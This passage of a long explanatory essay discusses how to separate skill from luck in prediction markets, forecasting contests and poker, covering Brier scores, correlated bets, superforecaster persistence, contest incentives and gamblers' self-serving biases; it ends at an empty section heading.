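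A trader who knows nothing about a market can still profit by copying someone who does. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) finds signs of possible insider trading in political markets, especially those about military action. Because the trades are public, fast traders can spot and copy them.

The test also misses the most obvious kind of insider, who opens an account, makes one large bet and leaves. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. Gomez-Cram and colleagues examined three accounts that had bet heavily on Maduro's removal shortly before it happened. Their test classed all three as lucky winners, because nobody can show skill with a single bet.

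Gomez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a separate rule to look for insiders. It flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, staked and won at least $1,000, and never traded again. These accounts' net buying predicted outcomes very strongly. But the rule selects accounts that made money, and an account that bets on only one event usually makes money by backing the side that wins, so the prediction is largely a result of how they chose the accounts. Nechepurenko adds that the rule would also flag ordinary newcomers who make one lucky bet and leave, and that nobody has measured how many of the 1,950 were insiders.

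Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, applied a similar test to bets on wars and diplomacy, and estimated how many accounts were skilled after allowing for luck. They also split each profit into a part for knowing whether an event would happen and a part for knowing when. A week before the US strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. The prices implied a 27% chance (20/75) that a strike, if it came that year, would come by February 28. Someone who bought the first contract made 80 cents, about 7 for expecting a strike at all and 73 for expecting it so soon.

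| | Profit from whether | Profit from when |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tested (at least five sets of related contracts) | 71,133 | 13,241 |
| Passed a 5% test | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated to be truly skilled | 0.0% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Passed on the later half, if they had passed on the earlier half | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Passed on the later half, if they had not | 6.4% | 9.0% |

More than 3,500 accounts passed the test for knowing whether events would happen. Their records would look impressive on their own, but these accounts were only 5% of those tested, which is the share luck would produce. The results for timing are better evidence of skill, and this time the second test used a later period. Among accounts that had traded in at least ten sets of contracts, the estimated share with true timing skill rose to between 7.0% and 10.7%.

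Fan and colleagues found little sign that the accounts with timing skill had inside information. Across all the contracts, what these accounts had bought in the past day did not help predict whether an event would happen within three days, after accounting for current prices. The successful accounts did 62% of their trading by posting offers and waiting for someone to accept them, compared with 36% for other accounts, measured by volume. Some of their profit may therefore have come from trading at good prices rather than from knowing dates in advance.

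### When many bets depend on one event

Testing thousands of people does not help much if all their results depend on the same few events. For example, an account could make thousands of bets on the 2024 US presidential election and still have only one result.

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied trades on the US exchange Kalshi in the month before the vote. They compared how often each group's purchases paid off with how often the prices implied they should, and divided the difference by the standard deviation it would have if the bets were independent.

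| Group of traders | Win rate implied by prices | Actual win rate | Standard deviations from expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trade | 43.8% | 27.5% | −50.6 |
| 2 to 10 trades | 48.9% | 54.9% | +53.2 |
| More than 100 trades, mostly on one side | 51.0% | 59.6% | +25.8 |
| More than 100 trades, on both sides | 51.4% | 50.7% | −3.0 |

Crane and Strumpf warn against treating these scores as formal tests, because every position depended on the same election. Suppose an account bought a Trump contract 10,000 times at 57 cents, about the average price that month. When Trump won, the account's score would have been about 87 standard deviations above zero, though the chance of that was 57% if the price was fair. The traders who made one bet put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, and would have looked like skilled forecasters if she had won.

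In postal areas where Trump got less than 40% of the vote in 2024, 33.7% of traders made a profit, compared with 50.6% where he got more than 60%. But profits were higher where his vote had risen since 2020. Among areas that voted the same way in 2020, each extra 10 points for Trump in 2024 went with about 12 cents more profit per dollar traded. Among areas that voted the same way in 2024, each extra 10 points for him in 2020 went with about 7 cents less. Crane and Strumpf argue that if people in Republican areas had been better forecasters, long-standing support for the party should have gone with higher profits.

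A simpler explanation is that traders in areas moving towards Trump bought more Trump contracts, and Trump won. Once Crane and Strumpf allowed for the share of each trader's money bet on Republican wins, the effect of the area's vote fell from 53 cents per dollar to 2 cents. Their regression then explained 56% of the differences in returns, up from 13%. This suggests that most of what looked like ability was exposure to a single result. Data from one election can't rule out skill entirely, because people in those areas may have noticed their neighbours changing their minds and bet accordingly.

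As a rough rule, if every pair of bets has a correlation of r, then n bets carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 bets carry about as much information as five independent ones.

Ignoring links between bets can undo a correction for multiple testing. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, simulated accounts whose bets were linked and applied a version of the false discovery method designed for dependent tests. Of the accounts they identified as skilled, 0.4% to 0.6% were false discoveries when they treated linked bets as a block, compared with 12.5% to 39.4% when they treated the bets as independent.

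Jia and Sun also give a typical rule for finding accounts worth copying, which requires, among other things, winning at least 65% of 20 or more events over 180 days. They note that passing it does not establish skill. Someone guessing on 20 even-money bets has a 13% chance of winning at least 13, and someone who pays 80 cents for favourites should win 80% of the time without any skill.

### The very best record may not belong to the best person

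The top performer is sometimes not the best choice among the people with good records. *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) describes a game of many rounds in which players differ in skill and success in one round can make success in the next more likely. This gives an early lucky break a lasting effect, as when a popular song gets more airtime because it is popular.

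The effect is easy to calculate in an extreme case. Suppose the players' chances of winning a round are 40%, 50% or 60%, in equal numbers. Half the players play 50 independent rounds. For the other half, the result of the first round repeats in the other 49. A player with 50 wins is almost certainly in the second group, where 50 wins are evidence of only one, so their expected chance of winning a round is 51%. A player with 35 wins must be in the first group, and their expected chance is nearly 60%, which makes them the better one to hire or copy despite the less impressive record.

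Denrell and Liu ran experiments in which people judged the skill of players in a game of this kind and were rewarded for accuracy. Participants tended to rate the most successful players as the most skilled, even though players in the next tier were more skilled on average. The most extreme results were a sign that luck had played an unusually large part.

However, this depends on luck affecting some people's results much more than others'. If everyone's luck follows the same bell curve, a higher record always implies a higher expected true rate, so the person at the top is still the best choice. The only mistake then is to expect them to stay as far ahead as they are now. Denrell and Liu accept that the answer depends on whether skill alone could have produced the extreme result.

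Before passing over the leader, we should therefore check whether the leader's results are noisier than others'. In poker, the number of hands often makes this obvious. A win rate of 40 big blinds per 100 hands shrinks to about 1 if it comes from 1,000 hands, while a rate of 10 over 100,000 hands shrinks only to nearly 8. Large stakes, borrowed money and bets that all depend on one event also make results noisier, and people who take those risks tend to crowd both the top and the bottom of any list ranked by profit.

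## Judge a forecaster's record

Forecasters who put probabilities on the same questions are easier to compare than traders, because nobody can get ahead by staking more money. But every question ends in a yes or no, and a single yes is weak evidence that 70% was a better forecast than 60%. Telling which of two good forecasters is better usually takes several hundred questions, more than most contests include.

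### What the Brier score measures

The Brier score for one question is (q − X)², where q is the stated probability and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event's true probability is p, the score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. On average this comes to:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is unavoidable chance, which is the same for everyone, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% should expect a score of 0.21, one who says 80% should expect 0.22, and one who says 95% should expect 0.27.

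Stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score, so forecasters who want to score well should state the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Because the error is squared, being 5 percentage points off adds only 0.0025 to the expected score, while being 30 points off adds 0.09.

The luck in a Brier score is (1 − 2q)(X − p), where q is the forecast probability, p is the true probability, and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the luck is zero. Luck can be large for confident forecasts. Someone who correctly gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the other time.

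Some contests use Brier's original version, which adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" and so doubles every score. On that scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2. Two published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

Even then, scores on different questions are not comparable. MacKay gives the example of forecasting rain in a wet place and a dry one. Someone who always forecasts the local frequency of rain scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. A score of 0.10 would therefore be excellent in the wet place but worse than this simple method in the dry one.

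Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a forecaster can still learn something from their own record by grouping similar forecasts. Suppose someone says 30% on 50 questions and 70% on another 50, and the events happen 40% and 60% of the time. Their average score splits into three parts:

- The events happened half the time overall, which gives a starting score of 0.25.
- The two groups really did differ, by 10 points each from the overall 50%. This improves the score by 0.1² = 0.01, a gain known as resolution.
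- The stated probabilities were 10 points too extreme in both groups. This worsens the score by 0.01, a cost known as poor calibration.

The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, the same as for someone who said 50% every time. The forecaster could tell likelier events from less likely ones, but overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Forecasts of 40% and 60%, instead of 30% and 70%, would have scored 0.24. But the standard error of a frequency over 50 questions is about 7 points, so a 10-point miss in one group could easily be chance.

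### How many questions it takes

Comparing two forecasters by the difference between their average scores on the same questions removes a lot of luck. In a contest of 100 questions with true probabilities spread from 5% to 95%, even a perfect forecaster's average score would vary by about 0.018 from one set of outcomes to another. Being 10 points off on every question would worsen the average by only 0.01.

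Some luck remains because, wherever two forecasters disagree, the outcome gives one of them a better score. On one question, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores is at most the gap between their forecasts. MacKay shows that over N independent questions, the standard deviation of the difference in their average scores is at most d/√N, where d is their typical (root-mean-square) disagreement. If they typically disagree by 15 percentage points, the limit after 100 questions is 0.015. At that limit, a lead of 0.02 is only 1.3 standard deviations, which is weak evidence.

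The table uses this formula to extend MacKay's earlier case of a forecaster who is always 10 points off on even-odds questions. The opponent is a perfect forecaster, so d is the size of the error.

| Typical error | Average cost in Brier score | Chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions | Questions before the gap is two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 31% | 1,600 |
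| 10 points | 0.01 | 16% | 400 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 2% | 100 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 0.1% | 44 |

As with poker hands, an 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about twice as many questions as the last column shows.

Two imperfect forecasters are harder to tell apart. Suppose one is typically off by 10 points and the other by 15, and their errors are unrelated. Their forecasts will typically differ by 18 points, but their expected scores will differ by only 0.0125. That gap would reach two standard deviations after about 830 even-odds questions. In Aldous's simulation of 100 questions with a range of probabilities, the better of two such forecasters had the better score 78% of the time.

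Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, published a simulation with similar results. It compared a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts contained random errors, repeating the comparison 1,000 times. It scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, instead of by squared error. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. Over 50 questions, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one who was off by 6.5 points on average did so about 24% of the time.

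The simulation assumed unrelated questions. Real ones are often linked, as election bets are, so a contest may need even more of them.

MacKay's own World Cup contest had 64 matches. The top 15 to 20 entrants scored within 0.1 of each other, and he estimates that their true ranks could be three to five places higher or lower. About half of these entrants did worse than if they had given a win, a draw and a loss a probability of one third each.

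### Why the winner of a large contest may not be the best

A better forecaster will usually beat any particular weaker one, but winning a contest means beating everyone at once. In Aldous's simulated contest, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300 entrants, whose forecasts were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

The reason is easiest to see in a contest of 100 even-odds questions, where each forecaster's score is the total over all questions. Each forecaster is off by the same amount on every question, randomly too high or too low.

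| Typical error | Expected total | Standard deviation due to luck | Total with three standard deviations of good luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 points | 25.25 | 0.5 | 23.75 |
| 10 points | 26 | 1 | 23 |
| 15 points | 27.25 | 1.5 | 22.75 |
| 20 points | 29 | 2 | 23 |
| 30 points | 34 | 3 | 25 |

The perfect forecasters always say 50% and always score exactly 25, so luck doesn't affect their scores. Less accurate entrants do worse on average, but each errs in a different pattern. Among a few hundred of them, somebody's errors will mostly be in the direction of what happened. The winning score is therefore about 23, which is better than the perfect forecasters can get. The worst entrants rarely win because their errors add more to their scores than even very good luck can take off.

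Aldous notes that forecasting differs from sport, where errors usually hurt a player and only rarely help by luck. A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% gains from the error almost as often as they lose.

The paradox depends on the best entrants being close to perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, it weakened because the best forecasters' scores were no longer nearly identical. Even then, the top ten finishers were among the very best forecasters less often than most people would guess. The pattern of errors also matters. If every entrant overestimated every probability, the most accurate one would have a fairly good chance of winning.

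The model's least realistic assumption is still that the entrants' errors are unrelated. A real field of 300 has fewer distinct patterns of error than the model assumes, which probably weakens the paradox, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the true probabilities. Seeing how contest winners do next time is a better test of whether they are skilled.

### Whether good forecasters stay good

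The largest body of evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, with thousands of volunteers. Each year they named the most accurate 2% of the volunteers "superforecasters".

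According to figures the research group AI Impacts cites from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, the correlation between all the volunteers' accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If only luck had separated the volunteers, about 2% would have kept it.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would leave only about a quarter of the top 2% in the top 2% a year later. One likely reason for the higher figure is that the project put its superforecasters on teams together. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, so some of the apparent lasting talent may have come from working with good colleagues. Some superforecasters did fall back, as expected from regression to the mean.

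*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects other estimates of how well accuracy on one set of questions predicts accuracy on another.

| Forecasters | What the study compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 515 Good Judgment volunteers | Random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment volunteers | Rank in one season and the next | 0.37 and 0.44 |
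| Good Judgment traders in prediction markets | Rank by earnings in one season and the next | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| 326 volunteers in a later IARPA contest | Two sets of 94 questions | 0.36 |
| 547 paid online workers in the same contest | Two sets of questions | 0.54 |

All of these correlations are well above zero, so forecasting skill is real and lasts for at least a year. The ranks by season are probably the best guide to how forecasters will do after a contest, because the second season comes later. Random halves cover the same period, so a person who happened to understand that year's events, or had plenty of free time, would do well in both. Based on the season ranks, we should expect a forecaster who finished one standard deviation better than average to finish about 0.4 standard deviations better than average next time.

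The 0.75 still seems surprisingly high, since these volunteers had answered only about 21 questions in each half. By the arithmetic above, that is far too few to tell two good forecasters apart. But a large pool of volunteers also includes many poor forecasters, and 21 questions can be enough to tell a good forecaster from a careless one.

Diligence also explains some of the lasting difference between forecasters. The Good Judgment Project let people change their forecasts and averaged their scores over the days a question was open, so someone who followed the news gained on most questions. Forecasters who updated often and in small steps tended to be more accurate. Diligence counts as skill here because it improves a person's expected results, but it may disappear if the person gets busier.

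Forecasters choose which questions to answer, so a raw average score can favour people who choose easy ones. The usual correction is to take each person's score on a question, subtract the average score of everyone who answered it, and divide by the standard deviation of those scores.

Himmelstein and colleagues have also used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill together with the difficulty of each question and how well the question separates good forecasters from bad. A question that almost everybody gets right does little to separate them, so it gets less weight. These models can also account for forecasting getting easier as the deadline approaches. In the later IARPA contest, however, they predicted accuracy on new questions slightly less well than simpler scores did, with correlations of 0.30 against 0.36 in one season and 0.53 against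 0.54 in the next.

### Score people against the crowd to find skill sooner

A contest of 100 questions can take most of a year to score, because the outcomes have to be known first. Proxy scoring gives an answer much sooner by replacing the outcome in the Brier formula with the crowd's combined forecast. If the crowd's combined forecast is 62% and a forecaster says 70%, the forecaster's proxy score is (0.70 − 0.62)² = 0.0064.

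Scoring a forecaster against the crowd's average forecast works because that average is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members and much less noisy than an outcome. If an event's true probability is 50%, the outcome counts as either 0% or 100%, so it is always 50 points from the truth, while the crowd's average might be 5 points away.

Compare again a perfect forecaster with one who is 10 points off, this time scoring both against the crowd's forecast. If the crowd's errors are unrelated to the forecasters' errors, the expected gap is still 0.01 per question, but luck moves it by only 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 per question, instead of the 0.1 we get when scoring against outcomes. In this ideal case, 4 questions scored against the crowd would be as informative as 400 scored against outcomes.

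Real crowds fall far short of this ideal, mainly because forecasters share the crowd's mistakes. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a 2017 study by Witkowski and colleagues, who compared pairs of forecasters by their proxy scores on 30 questions. The forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

In another study, 175 people each forecast 11 events five times. Their proxy scores had a correlation of 0.66 with their accuracy on the same events, but 0.44 when the researchers used some of the events to predict accuracy on the others. The 0.44 figure is the relevant one for finding talent. It is about as high as the correlation between rank in one season and rank in the next, but it comes from only 11 events.

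Proxy scores identify poor forecasters slightly better than excellent ones. Someone who knows something the crowd doesn't will disagree with it and get a bad proxy score, while someone who copies the crowd will get a perfect one. The method therefore works best when people forecast before they see what others think.

A contribution score avoids the first problem, but it can only be calculated once outcomes are known. It measures how much the crowd's accuracy falls when we leave one person out. If 19 people give identical forecasts and a twentieth is equally accurate but relies on different information, the twentieth adds more to the group's accuracy than any of the others.

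Personal traits can also be measured before any question closes, but they predict accuracy less well. In the studies Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, scores on tests of reasoning with numbers usually correlated with accuracy at 0.1 to 0.3, and scores on tests of political knowledge at 0.1 to 0.2. The correlation for education was 0.03 in one season of the later IARPA contest and 0.13 in another. For scientists' publication records, it was at most 0.15. In Tetlock's earlier study of experts, those in most demand as advisers and commentators tended to be more overconfident.

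### How prizes for first place reward bold forecasts

The Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters want the lowest expected score. A prize for first place changes what they want.

Suppose two forecasters are competing for a prize with one question left. Both think the event has a 50% chance, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 points. If both say 50%, they both score 0.25 and the leader wins. If the trailing forecaster says 90% instead, they score 0.01 if the event happens and take the lead. Their expected score worsens from 0.25 to 0.41, but their chance of winning the prize rises from zero to one half.

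The leader of a contest also has a reason not to submit honest probabilities. MacKay was ahead in his 2010 contest with a few games to go, and the head of his department, who had been submitting the bookmakers' odds all along, was second. MacKay replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones so that he could not lose, and then noticed that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds.

MacKay recommends collecting every forecast in advance, so that nobody can react to the rankings. This prevents late gambles, but in Aldous's contest an entrant who cares only about winning should still exaggerate from the start. Lower totals are better there, and the winning total is below anything an honest, perfectly informed forecaster could score on even-odds questions. Researchers have designed other scoring schemes that make honesty the best strategy in a contest.

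A bonus for beating a threshold has the same flaw. MacKay argues that a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the score. Anyone who judges forecasters by contest results should ask what the prize was, because some of the most extreme forecasts may not have been the entrants' real opinions.

### Why one spectacular call can be a bad sign

People often become famous for predicting a crash or a hit product that nearly everyone else missed. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be evidence of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to a few striking signs predict them often and eventually get one right.

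Suppose the economy crashes in 5 quarters out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts a crash in only 1 of the 100 quarters, with a 50% chance of being right. A bold one predicts a crash in 20 quarters and is right in 2 of them.

| | Careful | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes predicted correctly, per 100 quarters | 0.5 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0.5 | 18 |
| Crashes missed | 4.5 | 3 |
| Quarters wrong in total | 5 | 21 |

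If the two types of forecaster are equally common, four out of five people who correctly predict a given crash are the bold type, who are wrong four times as often as the other type. A reporter who picks an expert from those who predicted the last crash will usually pick a bold forecaster.

Denrell and Fang supported the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. People who had correctly predicted an extreme event had worse overall records than their peers, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang's research on the prediction of extreme events is mentioned*. In quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, the people closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall (Denrell, 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*).

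The survey evidence is thin. A critic at Daily Speculations, a traders' blog, points out that it covers only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and asks why the study did not use more recent data. Three years contain few extreme events, and those may have shared causes. The argument's logic doesn't depend on the survey, but any estimate of the share of famous forecasters the argument applies to depends on it.

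A striking correct prediction is still evidence of skill if we know how many other predictions the forecaster made. Someone who predicted three crashes in 20 years and got two right has a remarkable record. Counting only the crashes that happened is a mistake, because it rewards anyone who always predicts a crash.

For rare events such as earthquakes, MacKay suggests a payment that treats false alarms and missed disasters differently but still rewards honesty. A forecaster who states a probability q loses a share q of their normal fee, and if a disaster happens, they also pay a penalty of −ln q times the fee. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs about a tenth of the fee when nothing happens, but reduces the penalty from 13.8 times the fee to 2.3 times if an earthquake occurs.

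### Why an accurate forecaster can lose money

A forecaster can expect to profit on a prediction market while being less accurate than the market price, so making money isn't proof of accuracy, even when the profit isn't luck. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An event has a true probability of 60%, the market price is 50 cents, and the forecaster thinks the probability is 90%. The market is much closer to the truth, but the forecaster pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents on average.

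A forecaster can also have a better Brier score than the market and still lose money. Suppose a forecaster trades ten contracts, all priced at 50 cents. On nine of them the forecaster says 52% and the true probability is 45%. On the tenth the forecaster says 80%, which is exactly right. This forecaster's Brier score will on average be better than the market's, because the tenth forecast is much closer to the truth than the price is. But someone who buys one of each contract should expect to lose 9 × 5 = 45 cents on the first nine and gain only 30 cents on the tenth.

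The solution is to bet in proportion to the disagreement. Buying 2 of each of the nine contracts and 30 of the tenth loses 90 cents and gains $9. Gu and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. For a yes-or-no question, someone who buys 2(q − m) contracts, where q is their forecast and m is the market price, has an expected profit of:

expected profit = (m − p)² − (q − p)² + (q − m)² − trading costs

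The first two terms are the forecaster's advantage in accuracy over the market, and the third depends only on how much the two disagree. In the first example the forecaster's advantage is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, but the disagreement adds 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.08 per bet. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market will therefore make money on average, as long as the disagreement is large enough to cover the trading costs. A forecaster who only repeats the market price gains nothing, however accurate that price is.

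Gu and colleagues also proved that, for a given scoring rule, this is essentially the only way of betting that guarantees an expected profit to anyone who beats the market. When they tried it with real money, the AI model Gemini 3 turned $200 into about $361 in 26 days on Kalshi, where one of the researchers works. The return was 80%, or 24% without the three best and three worst trades. They describe this as a test of whether the method can work despite real trading costs, not as proof of an edge. The record is also short, covering 129 markets in one month.

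A score is also a better measure of a person's probabilities than profit, which is noisier because it depends on stakes, prices and timing. This may be why rankings by earnings in the Good Judgment Project persisted less from season to season than rankings by Brier score.

The best AI models are now slightly more accurate than market prices, which combine many people's judgements. Gu and colleagues tested 18 models on at least 600 events each. Compared with the market price at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score was better by 0.0076 (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0136), Claude Fable 5's by 0.0039 (0.0008 to 0.0073) and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 0.0033 (0.0003 to 0.0067). One version of GPT-5.5 was worse than the market by 0.0056 (0.0012 to 0.0101). The intervals overlap too much to rank the three leaders. Their true advantages are probably a little smaller than measured, because they are among the best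 of 18 models.

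## Judge your own results

People know more about their own decisions than anyone else does, but they have more reason to misread the results. They tend to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on bad luck or other people, a habit psychologists call self-serving attribution. Outcome bias makes people judge others too generously after good results and too harshly after bad ones. They judge themselves just as generously after good results but excuse the bad ones, so they overestimate their own skill.

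### Credit for wins and excuses for losses

Thomas Gilovich, who later co-wrote the 1985 basketball study, looked for this habit in gamblers. In *Biased Evaluation and Persistence in Gambling* (1983), he had people talk about the results of their bets on professional football games. They spent more time on their losses than on their wins. They accepted the wins at face value but explained away the losses as near wins. In another experiment, pointing out a fluke play that had helped decide a game had more effect on people who had lost their bets than on people who had won. Gilovich thought this helped explain why people keep gambling after repeated losses.

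Vanity may not be the only cause. The psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that people usually intend and expect to succeed, so a success seems to follow from their plan, while a failure seems to need another explanation.

The excuses are often true, which makes the habit hard to notice. The poker player whose aces lost a $300 pot to the last card was unlucky by about $239 and will probably remember it. If the aces had won, the player would have been lucky by about $61 and would probably not have noticed. In 44 such hands, the player should expect 9 losses and 35 wins. The bad luck in the losses adds up to about $2,150, and so does the good luck in the wins. A player who counts only the bad luck will think their results should have been $2,150 better.

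Some players also leave bad results out of their records. A columnist at the poker magazine Card Player describes players who "forget" some of the chips they bought, or who leave out a session because they were distracted or had two unlucky hands. The column is opinion, not data, but a calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a break-even player's results have a standard deviation of $300 per session. After 100 sessions, leaving out the worst 10 adds about $5,300 to the total and raises the average of the other 90 to about $58. A break-even player with a complete record would average at least that much over 100 sessions only about one time in 40.

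Counting wins instead of money has a similar effect. ScienceBlog's *the more hands you win the more money you lose* describes a study of online poker in which frequent small wins encouraged players, who had trouble seeing how much their occasional large losses offset those wins.

A near win or near loss can also change how lucky people feel. Wohl and Enzle, in *The effects of near wins and near losses on self-perceived personal luck*, found that gamblers who had narrowly escaped a big loss felt luckier than those who had narrowly missed a big win, though both groups had won the same amount.

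### The illusion of control

People sometimes believe they can influence results that depend only on chance. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, argued that this happens when a game of chance resembles a game of skill, for example because players compete or make choices. In one of her experiments, people bet on drawing a higher card than an opponent. They bet almost 50% more when the opponent seemed nervous than when the opponent seemed confident.

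Langer's best-known experiment used a $1 lottery among office workers, with pictures of football players as tickets. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, report that 27 people chose their own ticket and 26 received one from the experimenter. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96.

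In another lottery, Langer told some people the three numbers on their tickets one at a time over successive days, and told others all three at once. She then offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who learned their numbers one at a time, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to find the effect with coins and dice. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, cites four experiments by Kühberger and colleagues, published in 1995, that also suggest the effect is less robust than Langer implied.

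The largest test is *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020), in which Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with over 10,000 people and registered their plans in advance. The first nine, which used dice and chocolates, found almost no illusion of control. Later ones hid a prize in one of several boxes, and a minority of the people who chose a box thought it more likely than the others to hold the prize. But when the researchers also asked for ratings before the choice, these people had already favoured that box.

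So choosing seems to do little by itself. Clark and Wohl reply that lottery players often choose numbers they already think are special, such as family birthdays, so a mistaken belief can still guide the bet. They also note that people may refuse to swap a ticket because they would hate to see it win after giving it up. Langer's resale prices could partly reflect that fear rather than a belief that the ticket was more likely to win.

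### Early wins

Early success might affect people's beliefs about themselves more than making a choice does. In *Heads I Win, Tails It's Chance* (1975), Langer and Jane Roth had people guess 30 coin tosses, with the results fixed in advance so that everyone was right exactly 15 times. One group got 10 of its 15 correct guesses in the first half, another got 10 in the second half, and a third had them spread evenly. People in the first group rated their own ability to predict coin tosses higher than people in the other two groups did.

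Someone guessing coin tosses at random will get at least 10 of the first 15 right about 15% of the time.

Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people and the same sequences of wins and losses. Early winners estimated that they had guessed about 1.5 more tosses correctly than early losers estimated, and predicted about 6 more correct guesses in the next 100. Only the first difference passed the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were asking five questions. The largest effect was about half a standard deviation, compared with an average of 0.89 standard deviations in an earlier review of four studies.

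Eben and colleagues ran two more experiments with about 600 people each and found the effect again. In the second of these, participants guessed another 24 tosses in random order and answered the questions again. The early winners' lead over the early losers on a combined score fell from about 15 points to about 1. In all groups, people's estimates of their own ability stayed close to chance, so most still knew they were guessing.

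Late wins can also make luck look like skill. In *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013) had 334 people bet on computerised free kicks that they could not influence, and people credited their own skill and practice most when their wins came late. Ejova and colleagues point out that Langer and Roth's questions did not ask directly about control, and that some of the answers may have depended on memory. A late run of wins may look like learning, especially in a game where practice could plausibly help.

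The results from slot machines are mixed too. *Examining the Illusion of Control via Outcome Sequences* reports two online experiments. Early winners felt more in control than late winners when all wins were the same size, but the groups' total scores did not differ when the size of the wins varied.

Early wins can therefore raise people's opinion of themselves, but in a game of pure chance the effect is small and can fade quickly. It could be stronger in poker or investing, where skill matters and people have better reason to believe they have it.

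### How well poker players know their own skill

In *Do pokers players know how good they are?*, MacKay, Bard and colleagues (2014) had 278 gamblers play Texas hold'em against a computer program that could estimate their skill. Online players rated themselves higher than offline players did, but they played no better. Online players who also gambled more often offline or played for longer tended to rate themselves higher.

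In another study, *Forecasts of Relative Performance in Tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2007) paid players to forecast their own results accurately. They asked entrants in two poker tournaments what percentage of the field would go out before them. About 74% in the first tournament and 67% in the second expected to finish in the top half. On average they overestimated their finish by 10 and 7 percentage points, and their forecasts were no better than random guesses with an upward bias. Players in a chess tournament overestimated by about 7 points, but their forecasts were much better than random guesses.

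The poker players may still have known how skilled they were, since a single tournament depends mostly on luck. If skill explains about 3% of the variation in finishing places, a player whose skill is one standard deviation above the field's average should expect to finish ahead of only about 55% of the field. The clearer mistake was forecasting an extreme result. In the first tournament, 18.5% of those who answered expected to beat at least 90% of the field.

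Wins and losses also affect how people play. According to *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, experienced players typically play less cautiously after losing a big pot, apparently hoping to win the money back. The Irrelevant Investor, an investment blog, quotes a book by Allison Schrager that describes a study of more than 500,000 online hands, in which about two thirds of players played looser after a loss than after a win. A player who blames a whole downswing on bad luck may overlook a change in their play.

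Good players also chase losses. Lambrecht (2023), in *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, studied when the most frequent 1% of players in online two-player matches ended their sessions. The more skilled players were more likely to stop when ahead and carry on when behind, while the less skilled tended to do the opposite. But players who carried on when behind earned significantly less while trying to recover their losses.

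That habit also makes a record look better than it is. Suppose a player with no edge plays even-money matches and stops as soon as they are one match ahead or five behind. On average, they will finish ahead in five sessions out of six, but lose as much in the sixth as they won in the other five, so they only break even.

### Traders who learn to be overconfident

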